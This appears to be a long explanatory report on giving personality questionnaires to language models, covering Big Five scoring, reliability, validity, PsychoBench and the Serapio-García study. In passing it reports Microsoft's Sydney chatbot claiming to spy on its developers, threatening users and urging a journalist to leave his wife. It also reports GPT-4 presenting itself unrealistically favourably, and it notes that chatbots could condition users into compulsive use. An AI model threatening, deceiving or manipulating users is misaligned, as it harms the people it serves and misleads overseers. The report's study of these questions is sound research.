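# Psychological analysis of language models as a route to more human-like and engaging conversational AI

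## Personality tests and how they are given to a language model

Psychological analysis of language models uses psychologists' methods, mainly personality questionnaires, to study the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model (often called an LLM, for large language model) is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Since about 2022, researchers have been giving these models the tests that psychologists give to people, and some have combined the tests into standard batteries such as PsychoBench. Some researchers hope the results will help developers build more empathetic and engaging assistants. Critics reply that a model's questionnaire answers are not evidence of a personality and are only weak evidence of how it behaves. Others accept that developers can make an assistant warmer but doubt that the warmth does users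 much good. Much of this dispute depends on what the tests measure.

### Traits and the Big Five

A personality trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way. "Sociable" names a trait, while "afraid" usually names a passing state. *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) describes research which found that most people draw this line in much the same place. People think of states as brief and caused from outside, and of traits as long-lasting and caused from within. They also want to see a trait more often, and in a wider range of situations, than a state before they attribute it to anyone. This last condition is hard for chatbots to meet, because a single line of instructions can change their manner.

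Psychologists got their list of traits from dictionaries. The lexical hypothesis holds that most of the personality differences people care about have become words in their language. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert took almost 18,000 terms from an unabridged English dictionary that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. Raymond Cattell cut the 4,500 or so that named traits to 35 variables, mainly because it was impractical to run a factor analysis on more at the time. Factor analysis is a statistical method that groups ratings that rise and fall together across people and replaces each group with a single dimension. In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reanalysed ratings from eight samples and found five strong, recurring factors "and nothing more of any consequence".

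These became the Big Five: openness (curiosity, imagination), conscientiousness (order, reliability), extraversion (talkativeness, energy), agreeableness (kindness, trust) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low mood). The early studies all relied on Cattell's selection of words, so Lewis Goldberg repeated the exercise in 1990 with 1,710 adjectives and found the same five factors. Dutch researchers found them too, although their fifth factor concerned unconventionality and rebelliousness more than intellect. Goldberg had chosen the word "Big" to mean broad, as John and colleagues explain. Each dimension sums up many narrower traits, and the five scores are not meant to describe a person completely.

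Because the Big Five originated in the dictionary, they may partly reflect how people use words, in which case a system that learns from text should pick some of them up. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* extracted correlations between trait adjectives from language models instead of from surveys. It recovered part of the structure, but neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly and inconsistently.

### From ratings to a score

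The *Big Five Inventory (BFI)*, which John, Donahue and Kentle released in 1991, appears more often in this report than any other test. It has 44 short statements, all beginning "I see myself as someone who...", which the respondent rates from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). It is a self-report test, so the only data are the subject's answers about itself. The test's makers developed the statements from about 100 trait adjectives. They expanded the adjectives into phrases because people rate an adjective more consistently when it comes with some elaboration, as Soto and John point out in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*.

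| Trait | An item that counts towards it | An item that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Is talkative | Is reserved |
| Agreeableness | Is helpful and unselfish with others | Tends to find fault with others |
| Conscientiousness | Does a thorough job | Can be somewhat careless |
| Neuroticism | Worries a lot | Is relaxed, handles stress well |
| Openness | Is curious about many different things | Prefers work that is routine |

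The scorer reverses ratings for items in the right-hand column by subtracting them from 6, so 1 becomes 5 and 2 becomes 4. Extraversion has eight items, three of them reversed. Suppose someone gives 4 to "talkative", 5 to "full of energy", 4 to "generates a lot of enthusiasm", 3 to "has an assertive personality" and 4 to "outgoing, sociable". The same person gives 2 to "reserved", 1 to "tends to be quiet" and 3 to "sometimes shy, inhibited", which become 4, 5 and 3. The eight numbers total 32, and the extraversion score is their average, 4.0.

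Questionnaires include reversed items to catch acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever their content. Someone who answers 5 to everything would score 5.0 on a scale with no reversed items, but 3.5 on the BFI's extraversion scale and 4.2 on its openness scale, where only two of the ten items are reversed. Soto and John's revision, the BFI-2, has equal numbers of regular and reversed items on every scale, so the same person would score exactly 3.0. Some language models, like some people, agree with both a statement and its opposite.

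### Reliability

A test is reliable if it gives consistent results: across its own items, over time, or between two versions of it. The usual index of consistency across items is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

Here k is the number of items, and variance measures how widely the scores spread out across respondents. The idea is that if the items all track one thing, a person who scores high on one will tend to score high on the others. The totals then spread much further than the items would by themselves. Take four invented respondents and three items, after any reversing:

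| Respondent | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 14.5 |

The item variances add up to 5.5, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 5.5/14.5), or about 0.93. Suppose the same ratings within each item were swapped among the respondents, so that A answers 1, 3, 4, B answers 2, 2, 4, C answers 4, 2, 1 and D answers 5, 5, 3. The item variances stay the same, but the totals become 8, 8, 7 and 13, with a variance of 5.5, and alpha drops to zero. Alpha can even be negative, when high ratings on one item tend to go with low ratings on the others.

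In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) treated a Cronbach's alpha below 0.50 as unacceptable, 0.70 as the minimum acceptable value, and 0.90 or more as excellent. Because alpha assumes that all the items measure the same thing and tends to rise as items are added, they also computed two related indices and required all three to reach 0.70.

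A high alpha is also ambiguous when the test is given to a language model. It could mean that the model has a steady disposition, or merely that it has learned from text that people who are "outgoing" also tend to be "talkative".

### Validity

Validity is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. A personality test claims to measure a construct, an attribute such as agreeableness that nobody can observe directly, so the evidence for its validity has to be indirect. Most of this evidence consists of correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and express how closely two sets of scores move together.

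Convergent validity means that a test agrees with other tests of the same construct. When Soto and John compared the BFI-2 with five other Big Five questionnaires, matching scales correlated at between .72 and .92 on average. The .92 is with the original BFI, which supplied many of the BFI-2's items, so it slightly overstates the new test's convergent validity. Discriminant validity means that a test correlates only weakly with tests of other constructs. In the same data, mismatched scales, such as extraversion on one questionnaire and agreeableness on another, correlated at only about .21 in absolute value. For language models, Serapio-García and colleagues ask for a correlation of at least 0.60 between matching scales, and for the matching correlations to exceed the mismatched ones by at least 0.40 on average.

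Criterion validity is the extent to which test scores relate to things outside the test as theory predicts. In people, Soto and John found that agreeableness predicted peers' ratings of likeability better than the other four traits did. Serapio-García and colleagues used aggression as the criterion for agreeableness and checked whether a model's agreeableness scores fell as its aggression scores rose. But the aggression scores came from a second questionnaire given to the same model. Passing that check shows that the model's answers to the two questionnaires are related in the way human answers are, but not that a model with a high agreeableness score is any less hostile to its users.

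All of this evidence comes from one population at a time. Comparing a model's score with a person's also requires measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same construct in the same way in both groups. A person responds to the item "worries a lot" by recalling times they worried. A chatbot trained to deny having feelings may give it a 1 however anxious and hedging its ordinary replies are, so its 1 would not mean the same thing as a person's. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) liken the problem to using a questionnaire in a new culture without checking that its concepts still apply. They say researchers must test for equivalence between people and models before they assume it.

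### Putting the questions to a model

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has only learned to continue text. When given a questionnaire item, it may well continue with another item, since that is what tends to follow in a document. In the second stage, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of its output. This produces an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests and behaves as an assistant, and is the version the public uses. The difference affects test results. Serapio-García and colleagues tested PaLM, an older Google model, and got alphas between −0.55 and 0.67 from the base version with 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The alphas for the instruction-tuned version of the same size averaged in the mid to high 0.90s.

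Either kind of model works by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text, and that gives researchers two ways to administer a test. Take the item "I see myself as someone who is talkative", followed by the five-point scale and a request for a number. Suppose that the model's probabilities for what comes next are these (the figures are invented):

| Next piece of text | Probability | Share among the five numbers |
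|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | – |

One way to give a test item is to let the model write its answer. If the researcher sets it to always produce the most likely text, it writes 4 every time. If it samples according to the probabilities, which is closer to how most chatbots run, it writes 4 in about 36 runs out of 100 and 3 in about 24. In about 20 it writes no number, and may instead start to explain that an AI has no personality. The researcher then has to extract the answers from the text and decide how to handle refusals. *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual remedies, each of which alters the question a little: telling the model to reply with only a number, rephrasing the item in the third person, or giving the model a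 role to play.

The other method is to compare the probabilities of the five options directly, without having the chatbot write an answer. The most probable option is again 4, though a researcher who prefers a weighted average would record 3.6. Refusals disappear under this method, which is convenient but can mislead. If "anything else" had a probability of 0.70 and the probabilities of the five options shrank in proportion, the chatbot would decline to answer most of the time, but the comparison would still return a 4.

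Researchers cannot always choose between reading the probabilities a model assigns to the answers and asking it to pick one, because many companies do not release the probabilities. Serapio-García and colleagues had them for PaLM. For the other models, they used software that restricts the output to the permitted answers. They also put each item in a separate prompt, so a model's earlier answers did not become part of the text from which it predicted later ones. The two methods can give different results, as they did in work on language tests cited by Ye and colleagues.

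Neither method yields a Cronbach's alpha by itself, since alpha needs many respondents and a model is only one. Serapio-García and colleagues simulated respondents with persona prompts, which instruct the model to answer as a described character. One version of the "talkative" item followed a self-description by an aquarium blogger with a peanut allergy who hopes to own a ferret one day. They combined fifty such descriptions with five ways of introducing the item and five wordings of the scale, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Other researchers treat the model as a single individual and test whether its answers stay the same when the wording changes or the options are reordered. The two designs measure different things, and Ye and colleagues are right to insist on keeping them apart. The persona design measures how coherently a model can play many parts, and we learn much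 less from it about what the model is like without an assigned persona.

### Self-description, behaviour and perception

Even a flawless questionnaire would measure only how a model describes itself, which can differ from how it behaves and how people perceive it. For talkativeness, the self-description is the 4 in the example above. The behaviour is the length of its replies, or how often it keeps a conversation going after the user has what they came for. The perception is how talkative users rate it when asked. A model could rate itself 2, answer a yes-or-no question with six hundred words, and seem thorough to its users.

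Studies too often blur the difference between how a model behaves and how people perceive it, partly because the methods overlap. Some researchers analyse a model's free text instead of its questionnaire ratings. Counting certain kinds of words in that text measures behaviour. Asking people to read the model's essays and judge the writer's personality, as one study in the survey by Wen and colleagues did, measures perception, even when the paper reports the result simply as "the model's personality". Empathy can cause similar confusion because the word covers both understanding what someone feels and feeling something in response.

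People's test scores, their behaviour and the impression they make on others are related, but loosely enough that psychologists check. Soto and John compared 184 people's self-ratings with ratings by a peer and found correlations ranging from .42 for openness to .69 for extraversion. Researchers cannot assume similar correlations for a chatbot. Serapio-García and colleagues, who are among the more optimistic researchers in the field, acknowledge that a model's consistent answers about agreeableness may not reflect a tendency to behave agreeably in other tasks. Users never see the questionnaire, so its scores help a developer build an engaging assistant only to the extent that they predict how the assistant behaves or the impression it leaves.

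## The argument that better conversational AI needs psychological analysis

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Who Is ChatGPT?* that understanding a model's psychology can help researchers build "more human-like, empathetic, and engaging" communication tools. They reason that chatbots have become less like tools and more like assistants, so it is no longer enough to know how well they perform set tasks. They study a model's "psychological portrayal", the profile produced by its answers to psychological questionnaires. The paper introduced the PsychoBench battery and appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024 as *On the Humanity of Conversational AI*.

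### Reasons for wanting a profile

Huang and colleagues also give personalisation as a reason. Developers who understand a model's profile could tailor assistants to different users' preferences and needs, for example in health care, education and customer service. A tutoring company might want a patient assistant, while a bank might want a brisk one, and each could use a profile to judge how closely the model fits.

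Another reason is that users may trust an assistant more, and be more willing to engage with it and rely on it, if they see it as having a relatable personality and emotions. Huang and colleagues count this as a benefit, but it is only a benefit if the assistant deserves the trust. A likeable manner could lead people to rely more on advice that is no more accurate than before.

They also want people to be able to monitor models' "mental states", especially personality and temperament, as models become part of society. This makes sense even to someone who doubts that models have mental states, because a company that gave the same tests to every new version of its chatbot might notice that an update had made it colder or more hostile before its customers did. Huang and colleagues also hope that psychological study will expose biases and harmful behaviour, and show social scientists whether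 models can stand in for human survey respondents.

### The argument in four premises

Huang and colleagues do not set their argument out formally, but it seems to depend on four premises:

1. Language models have psychological profiles that tests can measure.
2. Those profiles bear on how the models behave in conversation.
3. Developers can change a model's profile, and its behaviour changes with it.
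4. Users are better off as a result.

The first premise need not imply that a chatbot has an inner life, so pointing out that chatbots have no feelings does not refute the argument. When Ye and colleagues apply the word "construct" to models, they mean a systematic pattern in the models' responses, and they make no claim about any experience behind it. They argue that measuring and controlling such patterns is valuable for users whatever models are like inside. *Machine Psychology* (2023), an early proposal to treat models as participants in psychology experiments, similarly argues that psychological terms can help explain a model's behaviour even if nothing in its network corresponds to them directly.

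The second premise is easier to challenge, because a model's description of itself may not match its behaviour. The third can fail for the same reason. A developer could raise a model's agreeableness score from 3 to 5 and still release an assistant as curt as the old one.

The fourth premise combines several aims that can conflict. A more engaging assistant may keep people talking longer than is good for them. A more human-like one may be worse for someone who just wants a train time. An empathetic reply can be wrong about the facts.

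### Helpful or necessary?

Huang and colleagues argue that psychological analysis helps developers build better assistants, but they do not defend the stronger claim that developers need it. They use the phrases "can guide" and "can contribute" to describe its role.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *The Mind in the Machine*, a survey of psychology in language-model research, report a "rising consensus that psychology is essential" for capturing human-like behaviour and interaction. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) argues that once a system persuades, reassures and apologises, its evaluation has to include psychological profiling. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models, measure performance under fixed conditions, but they do not show how a system behaves under social pressure or over a long conversation. Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Competence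 as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, want evaluators to examine how an interaction affects the user. They say that the concepts for doing so come from behavioural and clinical science and "cannot be developed adequately within a purely technical paradigm".

The strong version of the argument needs a fifth premise, that no other method would work as well. This is hard to defend because developers can already train a model on people's judgements of its replies. If people prefer the warmer of two replies, this training makes the model warmer without anyone having to measure its agreeableness.

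A defender could answer that people's preferences between two replies are a poor guide to what is good for them. Economides and colleagues propose panels that would judge replies by their psychological impact instead. I think this answer succeeds, but it supports studying the psychology of users and gives developers no reason to give the model a personality test. "Psychological analysis" can mean analysis of users or of models, and the claim that better conversational AI needs it is much more plausible for users.

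### What PsychoBench measured

PsychoBench consists of thirteen questionnaires, with 512 items in total, that psychologists had already used with people. Huang and colleagues sorted the questionnaires into four groups and took human scores from earlier studies for comparison.

| Group | Questionnaire | Items | Human comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Big Five Inventory | 44 | 1,221 young people in three Chinese provinces |
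| | Eysenck Personality Questionnaire | 100 | 902 people, mainly students and teachers |
| | Dark Triad Dirty Dozen (narcissism, manipulation, callousness) | 12 | 470 US psychology undergraduates |
| Interpersonal relationships | Bem's Sex Role Inventory | 60 | 151 workers in Montreal |
| | Basic vocational interests | 164 | 1,464 working adults in the US |
| | Implicit Culture Belief | 8 | 254 Hong Kong students about to go on exchange |
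| | Experiences in Close Relationships | 36 | 388 people who were dating or married |
| Motivation | General Self-Efficacy | 10 | 19,120 people in 25 countries or regions |
| | Life Orientation Test (optimism) | 10 | 1,288 people in the UK |
| | Love of Money Scale | 9 | 5,973 full-time employees in 30 countries or regions |
| Emotional abilities | Emotional Intelligence Scale | 33 | 346 people in the south-eastern US |
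| | Wong and Law Emotional Intelligence Scale | 16 | 418 Hong Kong undergraduates |
| | Empathy scale | 10 | 366 supervisors and subordinates in Guangdong and Macao |

Most of these comparison groups are narrow. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their "human norm" refers to specific populations, not a representative sample of the world. When they report that a model is more agreeable than people, they are comparing it with Chinese respondents whose average age is 20. The comparison group for one emotional intelligence questionnaire comes from the American South-East, and the group for the other comes from Hong Kong.

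The five models were OpenAI's text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 (the model then behind ChatGPT) and GPT-4, in order of release, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. All are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

The researchers told each model that it was a helpful assistant who could reply only with numbers. They explained the rating scale and then listed all the statements of one questionnaire in a single prompt. Each model completed each questionnaire ten times, with the statements reshuffled each time and its output randomness set at or near zero. The published score is the average of the ten runs.

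The spread of a model's scores across ten runs mostly reflects its sensitivity to question order, whereas the spread of human scores reflects differences between people, so ten runs of one model are not equivalent to ten respondents. Huang and colleagues statistically tested the difference between the model's average and the human average. A significant result means that the averages differ under this one prompt, but they might not differ under another.

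### GPT-4's scores

GPT-4's profile looks like a description of an ideal assistant. The table's last column shows the gap between GPT-4's scores and people's scores, divided by the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how widely they spread around their average.

| Scale and range | GPT-4 | People | Gap in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness (1–5) | 4.8 | 3.6 | +1.7 |
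| Conscientiousness (1–5) | 4.7 | 3.5 | +1.7 |
| Neuroticism (1–5) | 1.6 | 3.3 | −2.1 |
| Openness (1–5) | 4.2 | 3.9 | +0.4 |
| Extraversion (1–5) | 3.5 | 3.2 | +0.3 |
| Empathy (1–7) | 6.8 | 4.9 | +2.4 |
| Lying (0–21) | 18.0 | 7.1 (men), 6.9 (women) | +2.5, +2.8 |

The gaps in openness and extraversion are small enough that a different comparison group might reverse them. The other gaps are large. If scores followed a bell curve, an agreeableness score 1.7 standard deviations above average would put a person in roughly the top 5% of the group.

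Psychologists use the Lying scale of the Eysenck questionnaire to detect people who present themselves too favourably. Few people can honestly say yes to items such as "Are all your habits good and desirable ones?" GPT-4 scored 18.0 out of 21, which Huang and colleagues interpret as a sign of a "hypocritical" disposition and discuss among the models' negative traits. But a high Lying score also casts doubt on a respondent's other answers. A psychologist would not take a job applicant's 4.8 for agreeableness at face value if the applicant had the same Lying score, and there is the same reason to doubt GPT-4's 4.8. GPT-4's personality scores generally moved closer to human averages when the researchers bypassed its safety training, which suggests that the training had produced part of the flattering profile.

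A worse problem is that two tests in the same battery gave contradictory results for GPT-3.5's neuroticism. On the Big Five Inventory, it scored 2.3 out of 5, well below the human average of 3.3. On the Eysenck questionnaire, it scored 21.8 out of 24, while men averaged 10.5 and women 12.5. The older text-davinci-003 showed the same split, scoring 1.5 and 16.4, but GPT-4 scored low on both. The Eysenck questionnaire allows only yes or no answers, so a habit of answering yes might explain the contradiction, but Huang and colleagues do not discuss it. A developer deciding whether to make GPT-3.5 calmer would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which test they used.

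Different research teams can also reach opposite conclusions with the same test. *Humanizing LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of psychological measurement in language models, describes two studies that gave GPT-4 the Short Dark Triad questionnaire. One put its Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, at 2.44, below a human average of 2.96, and the other put it at 3.19. Dong and colleagues conclude that some models show reproducible patterns under particular prompts, but results still vary widely between tasks and settings.

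Newer work gives the first premise somewhat better support. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) profiles nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 20 dimensions. The two Claude models had nearly identical profiles, with low scores on dominance and fairly high scores on concern for others, while the two Gemini models differed clearly from each other. If the questionnaires picked up only noise, the Claude models would have been unlikely to match so closely. But the paper interprets the profiles as response tendencies shaped by training, not as evidence of a human-like personality.

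### The check against behaviour

Huang and colleagues knew that scores alone would not establish the second premise, so they looked for a link with behaviour. They told GPT-3.5 to be a hero, an ordinary person, a liar or a psychopath, and kept its default role of helpful assistant as a fifth condition. In each role, they gave it the PsychoBench tests and then two tests of behaviour. These were TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with one best answer, and SafetyQA, questions that may draw out harmful or toxic text. GPT-4 judged whether each SafetyQA reply was safe.

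| Role given to GPT-3.5 | Agreeableness (1–5) | Machiavellianism (1–9) | Lying (0–21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | 4.4 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Hero | 4.6 | 2.9 | 17.6 |
| Ordinary person | 4.2 | 2.8 | 13.2 |
| Liar | 4.0 | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| Psychopath | 1.9 | 8.4 | 1.5 |

Language models given the role of a liar or a psychopath scored high on the dark traits and produced more toxic text. The roles made little difference to accuracy on TruthfulQA, except that models playing the liar scored poorly. Huang and colleagues conclude that the scales have satisfactory validity for language models.

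This is better evidence than a second questionnaire would have been, because the researchers looked at what the model did. It also gives some support to the third premise, since a short instruction changed both the scores and the behaviour. But because the instruction caused both changes, the scores and the behaviour could agree even if the questionnaire measures nothing beyond the role. A model that can play a psychopath will answer a questionnaire like one and also write nastier replies. Testing one model in five roles doesn't show whether an ordinary assistant's scores, without a dramatic role, predict how it treats people, which is what a developer wants to know.

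The detailed scores also suggest that the choice of test matters. On the Big Five Inventory, the liar scored almost the same as the helpful assistant, with no trait differing by more than 0.4. A developer who used only that test would have missed the role that gave the worst answers on TruthfulQA, though the Dirty Dozen did reveal it. On the Lying scale, the hero scored higher than the liar, because the hero denied ordinary failings and the liar admitted to them.

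### From the scores to better assistants

PsychoBench is weakest as evidence for the claim about empathy. Huang and colleagues report that language models have notably higher emotional intelligence than the average person. They classify the emotional questionnaires as ability tests, a category in which they say most questions have objectively correct answers. Yet both emotional intelligence scales are self-report, so they measure only how good respondents think they are at recognising and managing emotions. GPT-4 also scored 39.9 out of 40 for confidence in its ability to handle life's challenges, against a human average of 29.6, but that score does not prove that it can handle them.

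Huang and colleagues cite separate research in which GPT-4 outscored 89% of people on a standardised test of emotional understanding. That result is more relevant to the claim than GPT-4's ratings of itself. But understanding an emotion in a test question is different from responding well to an upset person, and PsychoBench doesn't measure either ability.

No one in the study talked to the chatbots as a user, and the experiments did not measure satisfaction, trust or benefit. They therefore don't support the fourth premise, which needs evidence from research on how people respond to chatbots. In their ethics statement, Huang and colleagues warn readers not to treat a high PsychoBench score as a certificate that a model is fit for automated counselling or companionship, two of the uses in which a human-like, empathetic and engaging assistant would matter most.

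None of this refutes the weak version of the argument. A profile could still help a developer notice a change between versions or decide what to examine more closely. PsychoBench gives mixed support to the first premise, indirect support to the second, some support to the third and none to the fourth.

### Psychology beyond personality tests

By 2025 the case for psychology could be made without personality tests. Liu and colleagues reviewed 175 papers from late 2021 to early 2025 and found ideas from six branches of psychology in use at four stages of language model development. In the first stage, data collection and preparation, some researchers have used speech addressed to children because children learn language from it. In the second, initial training on text, others have borrowed theories of how children move from simple tasks to harder ones.

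In the third stage, further training turns a base model into an assistant. Liu and colleagues compare training on people's judgements to operant conditioning, in which rewards and punishments strengthen or weaken a behaviour. In the last stage, evaluation and use, researchers draw on personality and social psychology. For example, some test whether models can work out what someone else believes, and others give simulated negotiators different personalities.

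This claim is much broader than Huang and colleagues' original one and easier to defend, because a developer can use a theory about children or reward without believing that the model has a personality. The evidence for it is uneven, though. The 175 papers show that researchers often draw on psychology, but not that the resulting models are better than they would have been if engineers had reached the same methods by trial and error.

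The connection between psychology and language models is sometimes little more than a shared word. Liu and colleagues point out that "attention" in psychology means selective mental focus, whereas in a language model it is a way of weighting pieces of text. They criticise researchers for continuing to use the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into 16 types, despite doubts about its reliability and validity. They also think the field neglects useful ideas. One is shaping, in which a trainer rewards successive steps towards a behaviour. Another is the study of how personality develops over time, which might give a chatbot a more coherent character than a fixed description in its prompt.

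The best examples for Huang and colleagues' purpose come from theories of emotion and support. Ye and colleagues describe a system that uses a counselling theory of helping skills to guide a chatbot through the stages of a conversation. People rated the chatbot's emotional support as more effective. Other researchers have used theories of emotion to generate pairs of better and worse replies for training, or have rewarded a model when a separate program classified its replies as empathetic. In each case, psychology provides a description of a good supportive reply, and the improvement doesn't depend on knowing the model's Big Five scores.

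Economides and colleagues shift the focus further from the model and toward its effect on the user. In one of their examples, a user describes a conflict with someone and assumes that the other person acted out of malice. One assistant agrees and recommends a confrontation. The other acknowledges the user's feelings, considers several explanations and leaves the decision with the user. Ordinary tests might pass both replies as safe and helpful, but Economides and colleagues want evaluators to ask whether each one leaves the user better able to think, feel and decide. Their paper is conceptual and has no data showing that such tests work. Still, it identifies a difference that a personality profile would miss, because the first assistant might well score higher on agreeableness.

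A better knowledge of psychology can also help companies exploit their users. Unpredictable rewards are especially good at keeping people engaged, and Liu and colleagues warn that chatbots that give gratifying feedback unpredictably could condition users to return compulsively. A developer who measured only engagement would count this compulsive use as success. Liu and colleagues ask companies to disclose such mechanisms and professional bodies to set ethical guidelines.

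### A research programme in four steps

The argument implies a research programme with one step for each premise: measure a model's profile, validate it against behaviour, shape it, and test the result on users. Ye and colleagues organise their review in a similar order, covering what to measure and how, how well the measurements work, and how to improve models. They do not treat user tests as a separate stage, but the fourth premise requires them.

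Suppose a company wants its tutoring assistant to be more patient. It first chooses a test and gives it to the model in several wordings, so that the result does not depend on a single prompt. It then has to decide what counts as a high score. Ye and colleagues say that researchers have not agreed on standard settings for testing models or on a population to compare them with, so the company would probably do best to compare the assistant with its earlier versions.

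To validate the score, the company collects real tutoring conversations and asks people who have not seen the test results to rate the assistant's patience. If versions with higher scores do not get higher ratings, the company would do better to drop the test and work from the ratings.

If the score predicts the ratings, the company can try to shape the assistant by rewriting the prompt, training the model further, or adjusting the activity inside the network while the model runs. It should then repeat both the questionnaire and the ratings, since the questionnaire score may change without the ratings changing, and check that the explanations are still correct. Ye and colleagues describe methods for improving models through psychometrics as still at an early stage, since most research has focused on evaluating and comparing models.

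The last step is to assign students at random to the old assistant or the new one and see which group learns more. Longer sessions and higher satisfaction would not show that students learned more, since they might enjoy a patient tutor that lets them avoid the hard problems.

Even if students clearly learned more with the new assistant, that would support only the weak version of the argument. To test the strong version, the company would need a third group of students, using an assistant improved for the same purpose and with the same effort, but without any psychological measurement of the model. If those students learned as much as the students with the new assistant, the personality test would have been unnecessary.

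## The case that a model's personality can be measured and adjusted

Serapio-García and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt to show that personality tests work on language models. They released their study as a preprint in 2023 and published a peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The team came mainly from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the work.

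Microsoft's "Sydney" chatbot was part of the motive for this work. In 2023 it claimed to have spied on its developers, threatened users and encouraged a journalist to leave his wife. St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* recounts the episode and quotes Gregory Serapio-García, who argues that making rules for such systems is pointless unless people know what they are measuring.

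The researchers tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Many were pairs of base and instruction-tuned models of the same size, and most families included more than one size, so the researchers could look at the effects of training and size separately. The newest model was a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so all 18 are now well behind the best available.

### Linking one test to another

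The main test was the IPIP-NEO, a free Big Five questionnaire with 300 items, 60 for each trait. The 44-item BFI provided a second measure. Its items are based on trait adjectives, while the IPIP-NEO's describe more specific habits and preferences. Serapio-García and colleagues expected the IPIP-NEO to be harder for a language model, which could rely less on associations between adjectives.

They also gave the models 11 shorter tests of things that are related to the Big Five in people.

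| Trait | What should go with a high score | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | More positive emotion, less negative emotion | 2 |
| Neuroticism | Less positive emotion, more negative emotion | The same 2 |
| Agreeableness | Less physical aggression, verbal aggression, anger and hostility | 4 |
| Conscientiousness | Valuing achievement, conformity and security | 3 |
| Openness | Confidence in one's creativity, and seeing oneself as creative | 2 |

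The respondents were 1,250 simulated profiles per model. Each profile combined one of 50 short biographies with its own wording of the questions. The biographies came from PersonaChat, a collection of fictional self-descriptions that crowd workers wrote for dialogue research. One describes a vegan who loves country music, the beach and reading.

Each model answered all 419 items under each of the 1,250 profiles, for a total of 523,750 answers. Because the researchers used the same profiles for every test, they could pair the vegan profile's extraversion scores on the IPIP-NEO and the BFI. They always recorded the model's most probable answer, so repeating a prompt would have given the same answer, and every difference between profiles came from the wording of the prompt.

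### Which models passed

The table shows selected results. The pass marks were 0.70 for reliability, 0.60 for the correlation between matching scales and 0.40 for the gap.

| Model | Training | Cronbach's alpha, IPIP-NEO | Correlation between matching scales | Gap over mismatched scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | Base | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Llama 2 70B | Base | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
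| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Instruction-tuned | 0.76 to 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Instruction-tuned | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Instruction-tuned | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction-tuned | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Instruction-tuned | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

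(The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. Flan-PaLM is the instruction-tuned version of PaLM.)

Every base model failed. For all three sizes of the base Llama 2 model, a profile's extraversion score on one test did not predict its extraversion score on the other. The large instruction-tuned models mostly passed, and the best two reached an average correlation of 0.90.

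GPT-3.5 Turbo's matching scales agreed well, but its mismatched scales also correlated at 0.55 on average, so a character's score on one trait revealed a good deal about its scores on the others. Even GPT-4o's mismatched scales correlated at 0.42, twice the correlation of about 0.21 that Soto and John found in people with different questionnaires. Perhaps the models were portraying characters simpler than real people, with good qualities tending to occur together.

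The 11 related tests gave similar results. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement, 0.73 with valuing conformity and 0.59 with valuing security. In the larger instruction-tuned models from the PaLM and Llama 2 families, correlations between openness and the creativity tests ranged from 0.59 to 0.84. However, conscientiousness correlated more strongly with valuing achievement in the smallest Llama 2-Chat model than in the larger ones.

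Serapio-García and colleagues counted a correlation as a success if it matched or exceeded the one found in people. Counting stronger correlations is too generous, because a model can produce them by stereotyping. Many open-minded people, for example, do not think of themselves as creative, yet a model that almost never portrays such a person can score better under this rule than one that portrays people realistically.

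### Why training and size might matter

Training mattered more than size. The smallest Flan-PaLM, with 8 billion parameters, did better than base PaLM with 62 billion, and the smallest Llama 2-Chat did better than the largest base Llama 2.

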